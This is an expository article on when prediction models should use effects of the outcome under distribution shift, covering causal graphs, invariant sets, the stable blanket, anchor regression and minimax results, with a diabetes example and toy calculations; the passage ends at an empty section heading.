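# When using the effects of an outcome helps or harms prediction in new environments

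## Causes, effects and changing environments

People often train a prediction model in one setting and use it in another. Diabetes is one of the 16 cases that Nastl and Hardt tested in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). The model predicts whether a doctor has ever told a person that they have diabetes. It uses answers to a telephone health survey that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs, with more than 400,000 adult interviews a year. Some answers concern probable causes of diabetes, such as education and former smoking, and others concern probable effects, such as high blood pressure and heart disease. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt built the task for *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). They train the model on respondents who identify as White non-Hispanic and test it on everyone else. This split imitates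 a familiar problem in medicine, where studies recruit mostly white participants but the patients are more varied.

The question is when such a model should use the effects of the outcome it predicts. Effects can be very informative, which is why doctors diagnose from symptoms. But the link between a disease and its symptoms can differ between populations. For example, a survey records high blood pressure only if somebody has measured it, and some people see a doctor much more often than others. If the link changes after training, a model that relies on it can make large errors, with no upper bound when the outcome is a number that has none. If the link stays the same, leaving out the effect discards useful information.

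### Predicting from causes and predicting from effects

The distinction between causal and anticausal prediction goes back to Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, and to an earlier version of that paper, *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (2011). Prediction is causal when the inputs cause the output, and anticausal when the output causes the inputs. Their example of anticausal prediction is recognising handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, hold that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal.

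The direction of prediction matters if, as Schölkopf and colleagues assume, the process that turns a cause into its effect is independent of how common each value of the cause is. In their example of genetic splicing, the basic machinery is plausibly the same across species although the sequences differ, so a model of the machinery has a fair chance of working on a new species. Predicting a cause from its effect loses this advantage because, by Bayes' rule, the probability of a cause given its effect depends on how common the cause is. If diabetes is three times as common in one town as in another, a person who has a heart attack is more likely to have diabetes in the first town, even though diabetes damages hearts in the same way in both.

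Real data sets contain both causes and effects of the outcome, and telling them apart takes judgement. Nastl and Hardt count a variable as a cause of diabetes only if it almost certainly influences diabetes and the reverse is hard to argue. The four that qualify are education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex and marital status. Six count as effects by the same test in the opposite direction, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol, stroke and, less obviously, health insurance, since the cost of treatment pushes people to get cover. Another thirteen might be causes, but many of them could also be effects. For instance, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, and insulin therapy can cause weight gain.

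### The causal graph

A structural causal model makes these relations exact. It has one assignment for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a random noise term that stands for everything else. The noise terms are independent of one another. A variable's direct causes are its *parents*, and its assignment is its *mechanism*. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it helps produce, and it must contain no loops. A variable's *children* are the variables it causes directly, and its *descendants* are its children, their children, and so on.

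The following graph is a much simplified version of the diabetes case, and the arrows are stipulations made for the sake of illustration:

- E → education → diabetes
- diabetes → heart disease ← family history of heart disease
- diabetes → blood-pressure diagnosis ← E
- blood-pressure diagnosis → blood-pressure pills

Diabetes is the outcome, Y. Its only parent is education, its children are heart disease and the blood-pressure diagnosis, and the pills are a descendant but not a child.

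E is the *environment*, such as a population, a hospital or a year. An arrow from E into a variable means that the variable's mechanism may change from one environment to another. Such a change is usually called an *intervention*, even if nobody made it on purpose. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) allows interventions that hold the variable at a constant, replace it with noise, or only alter how strongly it responds to its parents. No arrow in the graph points into E. In the example, E changes how much schooling people get and how readily clinics diagnose high blood pressure, but not how diabetes damages the heart.

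That makes the blood-pressure diagnosis a *shifting effect*, a child of the outcome whose own mechanism changes between environments. Heart disease is a *stable effect*, because E neither alters its mechanism nor reaches it through a shifting effect. The pills are not stable, because E affects them through the diagnosis even though it has no arrow into them. Kühne and colleagues call shifting effects and everything downstream of them *forbidden descendants*, which here are the diagnosis and the pills.

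The graph has no arrow from E to diabetes, and most of the theory depends on its absence. Environments can change how common diabetes is by changing education, but they cannot change how education and chance produce diabetes. In *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*, Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that this assumption is strong but say that something like it seems necessary, because if the outcome's own mechanism can change in unknown ways, we cannot learn the new mechanism from past data. They consider the assumption reasonable in genetics when the task is to predict the expression of genes other than the one knocked out, since knocking out a gene directly affects only that gene's expression.

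For diabetes, it is doubtful that the environment E has no direct effect on the outcome. Gardner and colleagues report higher rates for every group other than White non-Hispanic people, but differences in measured causes might account for this. They also cite differences between populations in genetics and in how risk factors act. Either would amount to an arrow from E to diabetes, unless the data set contained the variables through which the difference works. With that arrow, even a model that uses only true causes could fail to transfer.

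### Reading independence off the graph

The graph shows which variables carry information about which others. Information travels along paths, which may follow arrows forwards or backwards. Whether a path carries information depends on how the arrows meet at each variable in the middle, and on whether the model *conditions* on that variable, that is, takes its value as known.

- In a **chain**, A → B → C, conditioning on B blocks the path. Once education is known, E has nothing to add about diabetes by way of education.
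- In a **fork**, A ← B → C, conditioning on B blocks the path too. Heart disease and blood-pressure diagnoses go together because diabetes contributes to both. Among people who all have diabetes, that source of association disappears.
- In a **collider**, A → B ← C, the path is blocked from the start. Conditioning on B opens it, and so does conditioning on any descendant of B.

A path is blocked if it is blocked at any point. If a set of variables blocks every path between two other variables, those two are independent given the set. An open path normally makes them dependent, but two open paths could cancel exactly. Researchers who want to rule this out assume *faithfulness*, meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies.

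People are often surprised that two independent causes can become dependent when their common effect, called a collider, is known. In the example graph, family history and diabetes are unrelated. But among people with heart disease, those with no family history of it are more likely to have diabetes, because their disease needs another explanation.

The same thing happens with E → X ← Y, where X is a shifting effect. Suppose that 10% of people have diabetes in each of two towns, and that clinics in both have diagnosed high blood pressure in 60% of those with diabetes. In the first town they have also diagnosed it in 20% of the people without diabetes. In the second, where healthy people rarely see a doctor, the figure is 5%. Out of 1,000 people in the first town, the diagnosis covers 60 with diabetes and 180 without, so a person with the diagnosis has a 25% chance of having diabetes. In the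 second town it covers 60 with and 45 without, and the chance is 57%. The town was irrelevant to diabetes until the model looked at blood pressure. (The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

If a model includes an effect, adding a good cause does not close the path again. Magliacane and colleagues describe a case with three measurements on mice, in which the first influences the second and the second influences the third. A drug changes the first and the third, and the task is to predict the second in treated mice. In untreated mice, the third measurement is the better predictor because its link to the second is less noisy, so ordinary variable selection picks it, either alone or with the first. In treated mice, both choices can give extremely biased predictions, and collecting data from more untreated mice does not help. The first measurement alone predicts less precisely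 but still works in treated mice.

### Risk and invariant sets

To compare predictors, the theory needs a measure of how badly they do. The *risk* of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there. With squared error,

Rₑ(f) = 𝔼ₑ[(Y − f(X))²],

where X stands for the predictors and 𝔼ₑ for the average over environment e. Within one environment the best possible f is the conditional mean, the average value of Y among cases with the same X. For a yes-or-no outcome such as diabetes, f is a predicted probability and the same formula applies.

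The *worst-case risk* of f is the largest value of Rₑ(f) over all the environments considered possible. These usually include environments that nobody has seen yet, and the analyst has to choose which ones to include. Two analysts who agree on every arrow in the graph may still rank the same predictors differently, because one expects clinics to change their habits slightly and the other wants protection against any change.

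A set of predictors is *invariant* if the outcome, given those predictors, has the same distribution in every environment. A rule fitted on an invariant set in one place is then the right rule for that set everywhere. The graph offers a way to find such sets. A *separating set* blocks every path between E and Y, and as Magliacane and colleagues note, every separating set is invariant. Here is how some candidates fare in the diabetes graph:

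| Predictors | Separating? | Path left open |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | E → education → diabetes |
| education | yes | |
| heart disease | no | E → education → diabetes |
| education, heart disease | yes | |
| education, heart disease, family history | yes | |
| education, blood-pressure diagnosis | no | E → diagnosis ← diabetes |
| education, blood-pressure pills | no | E → diagnosis ← diabetes, opened through the pills |

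Heart disease alone does not predict diabetes reliably in new environments, even though it is a stable effect of diabetes. The environment changes education, which changes how common diabetes is, so by Bayes' rule, as described earlier, the probability of diabetes given heart disease differs between environments. Adding education as a predictor fixes this. A stable effect is therefore safe to use only with the right other predictors.

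Invariance fixes the correct prediction rule, but Kühne and colleagues point out that the risk of a predictor based on the parents can still vary, because the parents take different values in different environments. If about half of people with little schooling had diabetes and few others did, a population with little schooling would be harder to predict even with a perfect rule. The risk is constant in the special case where the outcome is a function of its parents plus independent noise, and it then equals the variance of the noise. An invariant predictor can also be inaccurate. If E had no arrow into education, the empty set would be invariant, and the matching predictor would give everybody the same number.

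The other extreme is the *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of predictors that holds all the information about the outcome within a single environment. It consists of the outcome's parents, its children and its children's other parents. For diabetes, these are education, heart disease, the blood-pressure diagnosis and family history. Family history is included by the collider rule, because it helps to explain a case of heart disease. The pills are excluded because they add nothing once the diagnosis is known. No predictor does better than one based on the Markov blanket while the environment stays the same, but this blanket contains an effect that shifts between environments, so it is not invariant.

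There are three main positions on which variables to use:

- **Use only the causes.** In the example this means education alone, which remains an invariant set whatever interventions do to the other variables.
- **Add the stable effects.** This means education, heart disease and family history, a set that Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, call the *stable blanket* and obtain by computing the Markov blanket after removing the forbidden descendants.
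- **Use everything.** This accepts the shifting effects along with the rest, on the bet that real environments differ too little to make them harmful, and in all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks the models with every variable did predict better in the new population than those restricted to causes.

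## A worked example with one stable and one shifting effect

Which of these three positions gives the lowest risk depends on how far the shifting effects move, and a small model is enough to calculate it. Pfister and colleagues use one with a single cause and two effects, all of them numbers:

- X1 = ε1
- Y = X1 + εY
- X2 = Y + c + ε2
- X3 = Y + ε3

The noise terms ε are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The shift c depends on the environment. Y might be a patient's blood sugar, X1 a score for diet, and X2 and X3 the readings of two meters. Every hospital calibrates the X3 meter the same way, but the X2 meter is off by an amount c that differs between hospitals.

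X1 is the only parent of Y, X3 is a stable effect of Y, and X2 is a shifting effect of Y. A model that uses only the causes predicts Y from X1, one that adds the stable effects predicts it from X1 and X3 (the stable blanket), and one that uses every variable predicts it from all three.

### The risk of each predictor

Suppose that c = 0 in all the training data. X1 is then a guess at Y with an error of variance 1, and X2 and X3 are measurements of Y, each with an error of variance 1. Since the errors are independent and equally large, the best way to combine any of these variables is to take their plain average. To find the risk in a new environment with shift c, replace each variable by Y plus its error:

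- X1 misses Y by εY, so its risk is 1.
- (X1 + X3)/2 misses Y by (εY − ε3)/2, so its risk is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2.
- (X1 + X2 + X3)/3 misses Y by (εY − ε2 − ε3 − c)/3, so its risk is 1/3 + c²/9.

The shift does not affect the first two predictors because neither uses X2. It moves every prediction of the full model by c/3 in the same direction.

| Shift c | X1 | X1 and X3 | X1, X2 and X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
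| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 11.44 |

The full model has higher risk than the model using X1 and X3 once c² exceeds 1.5, a shift of about 1.22 in either direction. It has higher risk than the model using X1 alone once c² exceeds 6, a shift of about 2.45. X2 has a standard deviation of about 1.73 in training, so a shift of only 0.7 standard deviations makes including it harmful. Adding X3 to X1 halves the risk whatever c is.

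Including X2 lowers the risk from 0.50 to 0.33 at best, while a shift of 10 raises it to more than 11. Someone who cares about the average risk over many environments, rather than the worst case, should still include X2 if the average of c² is below 1.5. If a few environments have a shift of 10 and the rest have none, that condition holds only if the shifted environments are less than 1.5% of the total.

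Kühne and colleagues find the same pattern in a linear simulation where an adversary picks the most damaging intervention within a given limit. The all-variable predictor does well while the limit is tight, but its error rises sharply as the limit loosens. The errors of the other two predictors stay flat, and the stable blanket has a lower error than the parents.

### When training already contains shifts

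With c = 0 throughout, X2 and X3 are interchangeable in the training data. No method could tell from those data alone which of the two will shift, and collecting more of the same data would not help.

Now suppose that the training environments have different shifts, with mean 0 and variance v. (A constant shift shared by all of them would do no harm, because the intercept of the regression would absorb it. What matters is the change from the training average.) For someone who pools the data and fits a linear regression, X2 is now a noisier measurement of Y, with an error variance of 1 + v. The best weights are proportional to one over the error variance. Scaled to add up to 1, they are (1 + v)/(3 + 2v) for X1 and for X3, and 1/(3 + 2v) for X2. The risk in a new environment with shift c is then

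[2(1 + v)² + 1 + c²] / (3 + 2v)².

This is below 1/2, the risk of X1 and X3, as long as c² < 1.5 + 2v.

| Training variance v | Weight on X2 | Average risk in training | Shift at which X2 becomes harmful | Risk at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0.333 | 1.22 | 11.444 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.400 | 1.87 | 4.360 |
| 4 | 1/11 | 0.455 | 3.08 | 1.248 |
| 100 | 1/203 | 0.498 | 14.20 | 0.498 |

Ordinary regression is therefore protected against shifts like those in its training data. For any v, the full model predicts better than a model with only X1 and X3 unless the new shift is more than about 1.4 times the typical training shift, √v. But this protection comes from giving X2 less weight as v grows, so the benefit of including X2 also shrinks, and at v = 100 it is almost zero.

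Corollary 3.7 of Pfister and colleagues gives the general version for linear models. It assumes that each source of intervention acts directly on only one variable, and that its effects along different paths do not cancel out. It also assumes two training environments, whose shifts are independent random draws with mean zero. As the variance of these shifts goes to infinity, the weight that pooled least squares puts on every predictor outside the stable blanket goes to zero. In the toy model, that predictor is X2, with weight 1/(3 + 2v). For any finite v this weight is above zero, even with unlimited observations, so a large enough shift can still make the error arbitrarily large.

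Pfister and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random linear models in which shifts were weak in training (between −1 and 1) and strong in testing (between −10 and 10). In 542 of them, the Markov blanket contained no shifting effects, and the compared methods performed similarly. In the other 458, even anchor regression, which is designed for robustness, failed to generalise. Pfister and colleagues attribute this to the difference in strength between the training and test shifts.

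### Seen and unseen shifts

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method of that name, and the toy model shows both what the method can do and why it failed there. For a linear predictor with weight w on X2, a shift of size c adds w²c² to the risk. Pooled least squares minimises the average training risk, which includes w²v. Shifts no larger than √v add at most w²v, so the pooled fit is already the best linear predictor for the worst case among those shifts.

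Anchor regression extends this range. It splits the prediction error into a part that can be predicted from the environment and a remainder, and multiplies the squared size of the first part by a number γ that the analyst chooses. In the toy model this has the same effect as replacing v by γv. With v = 1 and γ = 5, the weight on X2 falls from 1/5 to 1/13, and the shift at which X2 becomes harmful rises from 1.87 to 3.39. *Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) generalises the method so that it also learns from environments that differ in how noisy a variable is, not only in its average. Extra noise in X2 harms prediction as a shift in its average does, and noise of variance s adds s/9 to the risk of the full model trained without shifts.

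If v = 0, however, γv is 0 for every γ, so anchor regression can amplify a shift only if it occurred in training.

The analyst must also guess how large the shifts will be. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves that a predictor optimal for one set of interventions can do worse than the causal predictor when the real interventions fall outside that set. In the toy model, the best linear predictor for shifts of up to 1 has weight 1/5 on X2. Its risk is at most 0.40 within that range, but it does worse than X1 alone for shifts above 4.

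Unseen shifts are a harder problem than the toy model suggests for someone who does not know the causal graph. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, analyse linear models in which some predictors, or combinations of predictors, shifted during training and others did not. As shifts in those that shifted during training grow, the worst-case risk of the best possible method levels off. As shifts in the others grow, it keeps rising in proportion to the square of the shift.

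Dropping X2 caps the risk at 1/2 in the toy model, but this is safe only because we know that X2 is an effect. Training data without shifts fit equally well with a world in which X1, X2 and X3 all cause Y, with a weight of 1/3 each. In that world, a shift of c in X2 alone moves Y by c/3, so the full model keeps its risk of 1/3, while the average of X1 and X3 has a risk of 1/2 + c²/9. The analyst cannot tell from the data whether the full model or the average is the dangerous one.

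Kostin and colleagues also compared methods on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. The training data included unmodified cells and cells with one of the three predictor genes knocked out. Anchor regression and the method of Shen and colleagues did best when the test cells had the same knockout. As the share of test cells with other knockouts rose, both fell further behind a method built for unseen shifts.

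### When the strength of the link changes

An environment can also change how strongly an effect responds to the outcome. Suppose that X2 = aY + ε2, with a = 1 in training and some other value later. The full model, with its weights of 1/3, now misses Y by

[(1 − a)X1 + (2 − a)εY − ε2 − ε3] / 3,

so its risk is [(1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 2]/9. At a = 1 this gives 1/3, as before. If the link breaks (a = 0), the risk is 7/9, which is worse than X1 and X3 but still better than X1 alone. If the link reverses (a = −1), it is 15/9, worse than both.

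Strengthening the link between Y and X2 does less harm than weakening it. At a = 2 the risk is again 1/3, and it is slightly lower between a = 1 and a = 2. This is because the average of the three variables moves too little when Y is unusually high or low for its X1, and a larger a partly corrects this. The full model has lower risk than the model with X1 and X3 for any a between 0.5 and 2.5, and lower risk than the model with X1 alone for any a between about −0.30 and 3.30.

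Changing a from 1 to −1 reverses the link but leaves X2's mean at 0 and its variance at 3, so checking each predictor's distribution separately won't reveal the reversal. It appears only in how X2 varies with the other variables.

### When the risk has no upper limit

The risk of the full model grows without limit only if the shift can grow without limit, the predictor keeps responding to it, and the loss is unbounded. Many real cases do not meet all three conditions.

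Shifts may be limited in size, for example because a meter has a maximum reading or because a yes-or-no diagnosis can change at most from never to always. If no shift can exceed size C, the full model trained without shifts has a risk of at most 1/3 + C²/9. This bound could still be far too high, but an analyst can compare it with the risk of 1/2 that X1 and X3 guarantee.

A linear model's predictions keep changing as a shift grows, so the error of ordinary least squares may be arbitrarily high after an intervention, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues say. But a decision tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of those outcomes. As the shift in X2 grows, the tree's predictions become badly wrong and then stop changing. Since Y has not changed, the risk levels off. Capping X2 at its largest training value has a similar effect on a linear model.

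When a model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, its squared error (the Brier score) cannot exceed 1. This is a weak guarantee, because always predicting 1/2 gives an error of 0.25. Suppose that half of all cases are positive, and that the only predictor is an effect that matches the outcome 90% of the time in training. The best model predicts a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and its risk (average squared error) is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. If the effect later matches only half the time, the risk is 0.41, and if it matches 10% of the time, the risk is 0.73. The model is worse than the constant guess when the match rate falls below 70%.

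Kühne and colleagues saw large losses from a shifting effect under this score on a physical device, a tunnel with a light source and sensors along it. They predicted a yes-or-no outcome constructed from one infrared sensor and allowed interventions on two sensors further along. The interventions were chosen to lower the average prediction rather than to maximize error, but when a wide range of them was available, the model with all the variables still had the highest error of those compared.

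Using only the causes can also lead to unlimited risk if the mechanism of Y changes, which the calculations above assume it does not. Suppose that an environment adds d to Y itself, so that Y = X1 + d + εY, and that c = 0. The risk of X1 alone becomes 1 + d², that of X1 and X3 becomes 1/2 + d²/4, and that of the full model becomes 1/3 + d²/9. Using the value of X3 as the prediction has a risk of 1 for every d, because X3 shifts by the same amount as Y. For this kind of change, the effects are safer predictors than the cause. If Y, X2 and X3 could all shift independently and without limit, every linear predictor would have unlimited risk, because no choice of weights cancels all three shifts.

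## The case for using only the causes

People who recommend using only the causes assume that environments can differ in any way except in how the outcome arises from its direct causes. If the other variables can change enough, a predictor that uses only the direct causes has a guarantee that no other predictor has.

### Why the rule for the outcome stays the same

The idea comes from economics. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces it to a 1943 paper by Trygve Haavelmo. It is also called *autonomy*, a term for which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, cite Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Structural equations are autonomous if replacing one of them leaves the others unchanged. For example, a hospital can recalibrate its blood-sugar meters without changing how diet affects blood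 sugar.

Peters and colleagues prove that in a linear model, if no intervention acts on the outcome Y, then cases with the same parent values have the same distribution of Y in every environment. The model is Y = β·X + ε, where β·X is the weighted sum of the predictors, only the parents have non-zero weights, and the noise ε is independent of the parents. Intervening on variables other than Y can change the parents' values, but it changes neither β nor the distribution of ε. Bühlmann states the result without assuming linearity and calls the proof trivial. The result holds even if interventions add or remove arrows among the other variables, as long as the equation for Y stays the same.

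Because the noise is additive, the predictor with weights β also has the same risk in every environment, as X1 alone does in the toy model.

Real data sometimes show this pattern. Biologists measured gene activity in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. Peters and colleagues report that the activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in the second group, although they plotted no strain in which that gene itself was deleted. After accounting for the activity of another gene, YPL273W, they found no significant difference in YMR321C's activity between the groups. This would make sense if YPL273W were a cause of YMR321C, but the test may have had too little data to detect a difference. For other pairs of genes, the relation clearly changed between the groups.

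The argument holds only if the model uses every direct cause of Y. An indirect cause can't replace a direct one. Suppose that parental income affects diabetes only through education. A model that uses income instead of education will make errors when a scholarship scheme weakens the link between the two. Omitting a direct cause can be just as harmful. If Y also depends on an unmeasured cause, and that cause rises by d in a new environment, the data look as if Y itself had shifted by d. In the toy model, that kind of shift made the effects safer predictors than the cause.

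Identifying the causes is a serious practical problem. In their task of predicting deaths in hospital, Nastl and Hardt were confident enough to label only 5 of 7,491 variables as causes, and they acknowledge that strict labelling may exclude relevant direct causes. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) also note in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* that training data cannot settle whether the invariance will hold in a new environment.

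### The minimax theorem

A predictor is *minimax* if it has the smallest worst-case risk. The central theorem, which Nastl and Hardt restate from Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, imagines an adversary who can set every variable except Y to any value. Against this adversary, the causal weights β are minimax:

β = argmin_b sup_a 𝔼ₐ[(Y − b·X)²],

where b is any set of weights and 𝔼ₐ is the average when the adversary sets the predictors X to the values a. For a linear model with squared error, the proof takes four steps.

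1. The adversary sets X to a. The equation for Y still holds, so Y = β·a + ε. The noise keeps its mean of 0 and its variance, σ².
2. A predictor with weights b predicts b·a. It misses Y by (β − b)·a + ε, so its risk is σ² + ((β − b)·a)².
3. If b = β, the second term is zero whatever the adversary does, and the risk is always σ².
4. If b differs from β in any weight, the adversary can choose a = t(β − b). The second term is then t² times a positive constant, and it grows without limit as t grows.

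The worst-case risk is therefore σ² for the causal weights and infinite for all other weights. By this standard, a weight of 0.001 on an effect is as bad as a weight of 1.

Effects carry no information about Y here because the adversary sets them directly, which cuts the arrow from Y. A model trained before the change still uses them, however. Suppose that in the toy model the adversary sets the diet score X1 to 0 and both meters to 10. Y is then 0 on average, but the model with X1 and X3 predicts 5 and has a risk of 26. The model with all three variables has a risk of about 45, while the model with X1 alone still has a risk of 1. The model with X1 and X3 was safe when only X2 could shift, but it fails here because the adversary can also change X3.

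### How much change is enough

An adversary with unlimited power may seem far-fetched, but Christiansen and colleagues prove that a much weaker one is enough. They write the outcome as Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ is everything else that affects Y. ξ has mean zero but may be related to the predictors. Effects of Y fit this description. In the toy model X3 = X1 + εY + ε3, so X3 contains εY, the noise in Y. For any other prediction function g, the risk in an environment is

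𝔼[(f(X) − g(X))²] + Var(ξ) + 2𝔼[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

The first term is the error added by departing from f, and the second is the same in every environment. The third can be negative, but only if the predictors carry information about ξ. This is how a model that uses effects can predict better than the causal function.

If the predictors are independent of ξ in even one possible environment, the third term is zero there, so g has a risk of at least Var(ξ). The causal function has a risk of exactly Var(ξ) in every environment, so no g has a smaller worst-case risk. This argument doesn't require linearity or extreme values.

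For example, suppose a hospital has a faulty batch of meters whose readings are random numbers with the same mean and variance as in training. The distribution of each meter's readings would look normal, but the model with X1 and X3 would have a risk of 2 and the model with all three variables a risk of 2.11, compared with 1 for X1 alone. Anyone who thinks such a hospital is possible and cares only about the worst case should use X1 alone.

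Christiansen and colleagues also show that, for linear predictors, the causal function is the only minimax solution even when the adversary only adds shifts to the predictors and breaks no links. This holds if the shifts can grow without limit in every direction, so that no weighted combination of the predictors stays within bounds.

Sometimes the causes even win on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study an effect Z = γY + η, where η is noise and the strength γ varies randomly between environments. If γ has mean zero and variance Σ², giving Z a weight of w adds

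w²(Σ²𝔼[Y²] + Var(η))

to the average risk over new environments. This is because Z is unrelated to Y on average, however strong the link is in any one place. A regression on pooled training data still gives Z some weight, since the few values of γ in training rarely cancel out. In simulations with two training environments, the error of the pooled regression rose with Σ², while that of the causes stayed the same. If the mean of γ is not zero, the causes win only once γ varies enough. Most symptoms of a disease are not like this, as their strength may vary but their direction rarely does.

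### If some effects cannot change

The theorem assumes that the adversary can interfere as strongly as he likes with every variable except Y. If he can't interfere with X3, the average of X1 and X3 keeps its risk of 1/2 whatever he does to X1 and X2. In that case, the argument gives a reason to exclude X2 but not X3.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove that for any invariant set S, not just the parents, the predictor that uses S is minimax over all environments in which Y has the same distribution given S. In the toy model, both X1 alone and X1 with X3 are invariant if only X2 can shift. Each is minimax over its own class of environments, so the theorem does not determine which set to prefer.

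Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest weakening the adversary by limiting the size of the interventions, treating some directions as more important than others, or protecting only against changes in the variables that are likely to change. Nastl and Hardt note that under mild interventions the lowest achievable error can be much smaller than the error of the causal weights. In their simulations, predicting from the causes alone worked best only after a strong shift.

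Supporters of causes-only prediction can reply that each extra effect requires an extra assumption. A model that uses only the parents of Y relies on Y's mechanism staying fixed. A model that also uses ten effects relies on eleven mechanisms staying fixed, and a mistake about any of them can lead to large errors. The causes-only model is also harder to game, because nobody can change its prediction by altering an effect of Y alone.

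### Learning the causal function

The theorem concerns the true causal function, but analysts have to estimate it. If a hidden variable affects both a parent and Y, regressing Y on its parents gives the wrong function. Christiansen and colleagues show that the true function can still be minimax. To find it, analysts may need an instrument, a variable that influences Y only through the predictors.

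Strong interventions also push the parents outside the range of the training data. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the causal function could be any continuous function, no predictor is guaranteed to predict well there, even one that matches the true function perfectly within the training range. For any predictor, there are models that fit the training data under which its worst-case risk exceeds the best possible worst-case risk by as much as we like. A linear function avoids this problem because its values in one region determine its values everywhere.

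The guarantee is weaker if we assume only that the slope of the causal function never exceeds K. Suppose also that new cases lie at most a distance δ outside the training data, and that some intervention makes the predictors independent of ξ. A predictor that is correct within the training range then has a worst-case risk within 4δ²K² + 4δK√Var(ξ) of the best possible. A guarantee under arbitrarily strong interventions therefore depends on knowing the shape of the causal function where there are no data.

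Nonlinear models also make it harder to find a compromise between using only the causes and using ordinary regression. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, point out that existing causality-inspired methods could guarantee protection against shifts of limited size only in linear settings. Their method is for nonlinear models.

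### When the causes say little about the outcome

The most common objection is that causes can be weak predictors, so the risk of using them alone may be constant across environments but high. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if a function has a smaller worst-case risk than the causal function, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most 4Var(ξ). Using effects therefore adds little when the causes almost determine the outcome, but it may help a lot when they do not. If the toy model had ten meters as reliable as X3, the average of X1 and the ten readings would have a risk of 1/11, compared with 1 for X1 alone.

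In the extreme case, every measured variable is an effect, as when a model recognises handwritten digits from images. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, point out that the outcome then has no parents among the predictors, so the causal predictor is vacuous. It would ignore the image and give the same ten probabilities every time. Even those probabilities may be wrong in a new environment, because the mechanism of an outcome with no parents is just its base rate, and base rates often differ between environments.

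Jiang and Veitch respond by assuming that the only thing that changes between environments is the distribution of an unobserved common cause of the outcome and some of the features. Under this narrower class of shifts, predictors that use effects can be invariant, and there are methods for finding them.

Defenders of using only the causes can accept all of this, because they want a guarantee more than average accuracy. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the causal model as the one that works best under arbitrarily strong interventions, and they acknowledge that it usually predicts less well than least squares on the training distribution. On this view, if every measured variable's link to the outcome could break, no variable is safe to use and a constant prediction is correct. Anyone who finds that absurd must believe that some of those links will hold. This is easy to believe for handwritten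 digits, since people will go on writing a 7 in much the same way, but it is a claim about handwriting that the minimax theorem can neither support nor refute.

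## The case for adding the effects that stay stable

People often have good reason to think that some links between an outcome and its effects will stay the same in new environments. Diabetes damages the heart in much the same way everywhere, even though clinics differ in how readily they diagnose high blood pressure. Leaving heart disease out of the predictors because the blood-pressure diagnoses are unreliable lowers accuracy and gives no protection against changes between clinics. In the toy model, adding the reliable meter X3 to the diet score X1 halved the risk, whatever happened to the other meter.

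In a larger graph, it is harder to tell which effects are safe to use. A change elsewhere in the graph can shift a variable's distribution, and a stable effect can worsen predictions in new environments if the model omits another of the effect's causes. An analyst who knows the causal graph can avoid both problems by using the stable blanket as the set of predictors. Estimating the stable blanket without the graph is a separate problem.

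### Building the stable blanket

The construction starts from the graph, including the arrows that leave the environment E.

1. Mark every child of Y that has an arrow from E. These are the shifting effects.
2. Strike the marked variables and everything downstream of them. These are the forbidden descendants.
3. From the variables that survive, take the parents of Y, the children of Y and the other parents of those children.

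If C stands for the surviving children of Y, and PA for "the parents of", the stable blanket is

SB(Y) = PA(Y) ∪ C ∪ (PA(C) \ {Y}).

Pfister and colleagues define it as the smallest set of surviving variables that makes the others irrelevant to Y. They prove that this is the set in step 3.

Kühne and colleagues' running example is a graph with five predictors, V1 to V5. E has arrows into V1 and V4. V1 is a cause of Y, V3 and V4 are effects of Y, V4 also depends on V2, and V5 is downstream of V4. Step 1 marks only V4, because V1 shifts but is not an effect of Y. Step 2 removes V4 and V5. The remaining three predictors all qualify in step 3, so the stable blanket is {V1, V2, V3}. V2 stays because it is a cause of V4 and so is not downstream of it.

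An arrow from E therefore changes the stable blanket only if it points into a child of Y. If E points into no child of Y, step 2 removes nothing, and the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket. If E points into every variable except Y, step 2 removes every effect, and only the parents remain. Using only the causes is thus a special case that suits an analyst who does not trust the mechanism of any effect. An analyst who uses only the causes and one who adds stable effects may agree on every theorem and differ only in which arrows they draw from E.

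### Why a variable downstream of a shifting effect must go

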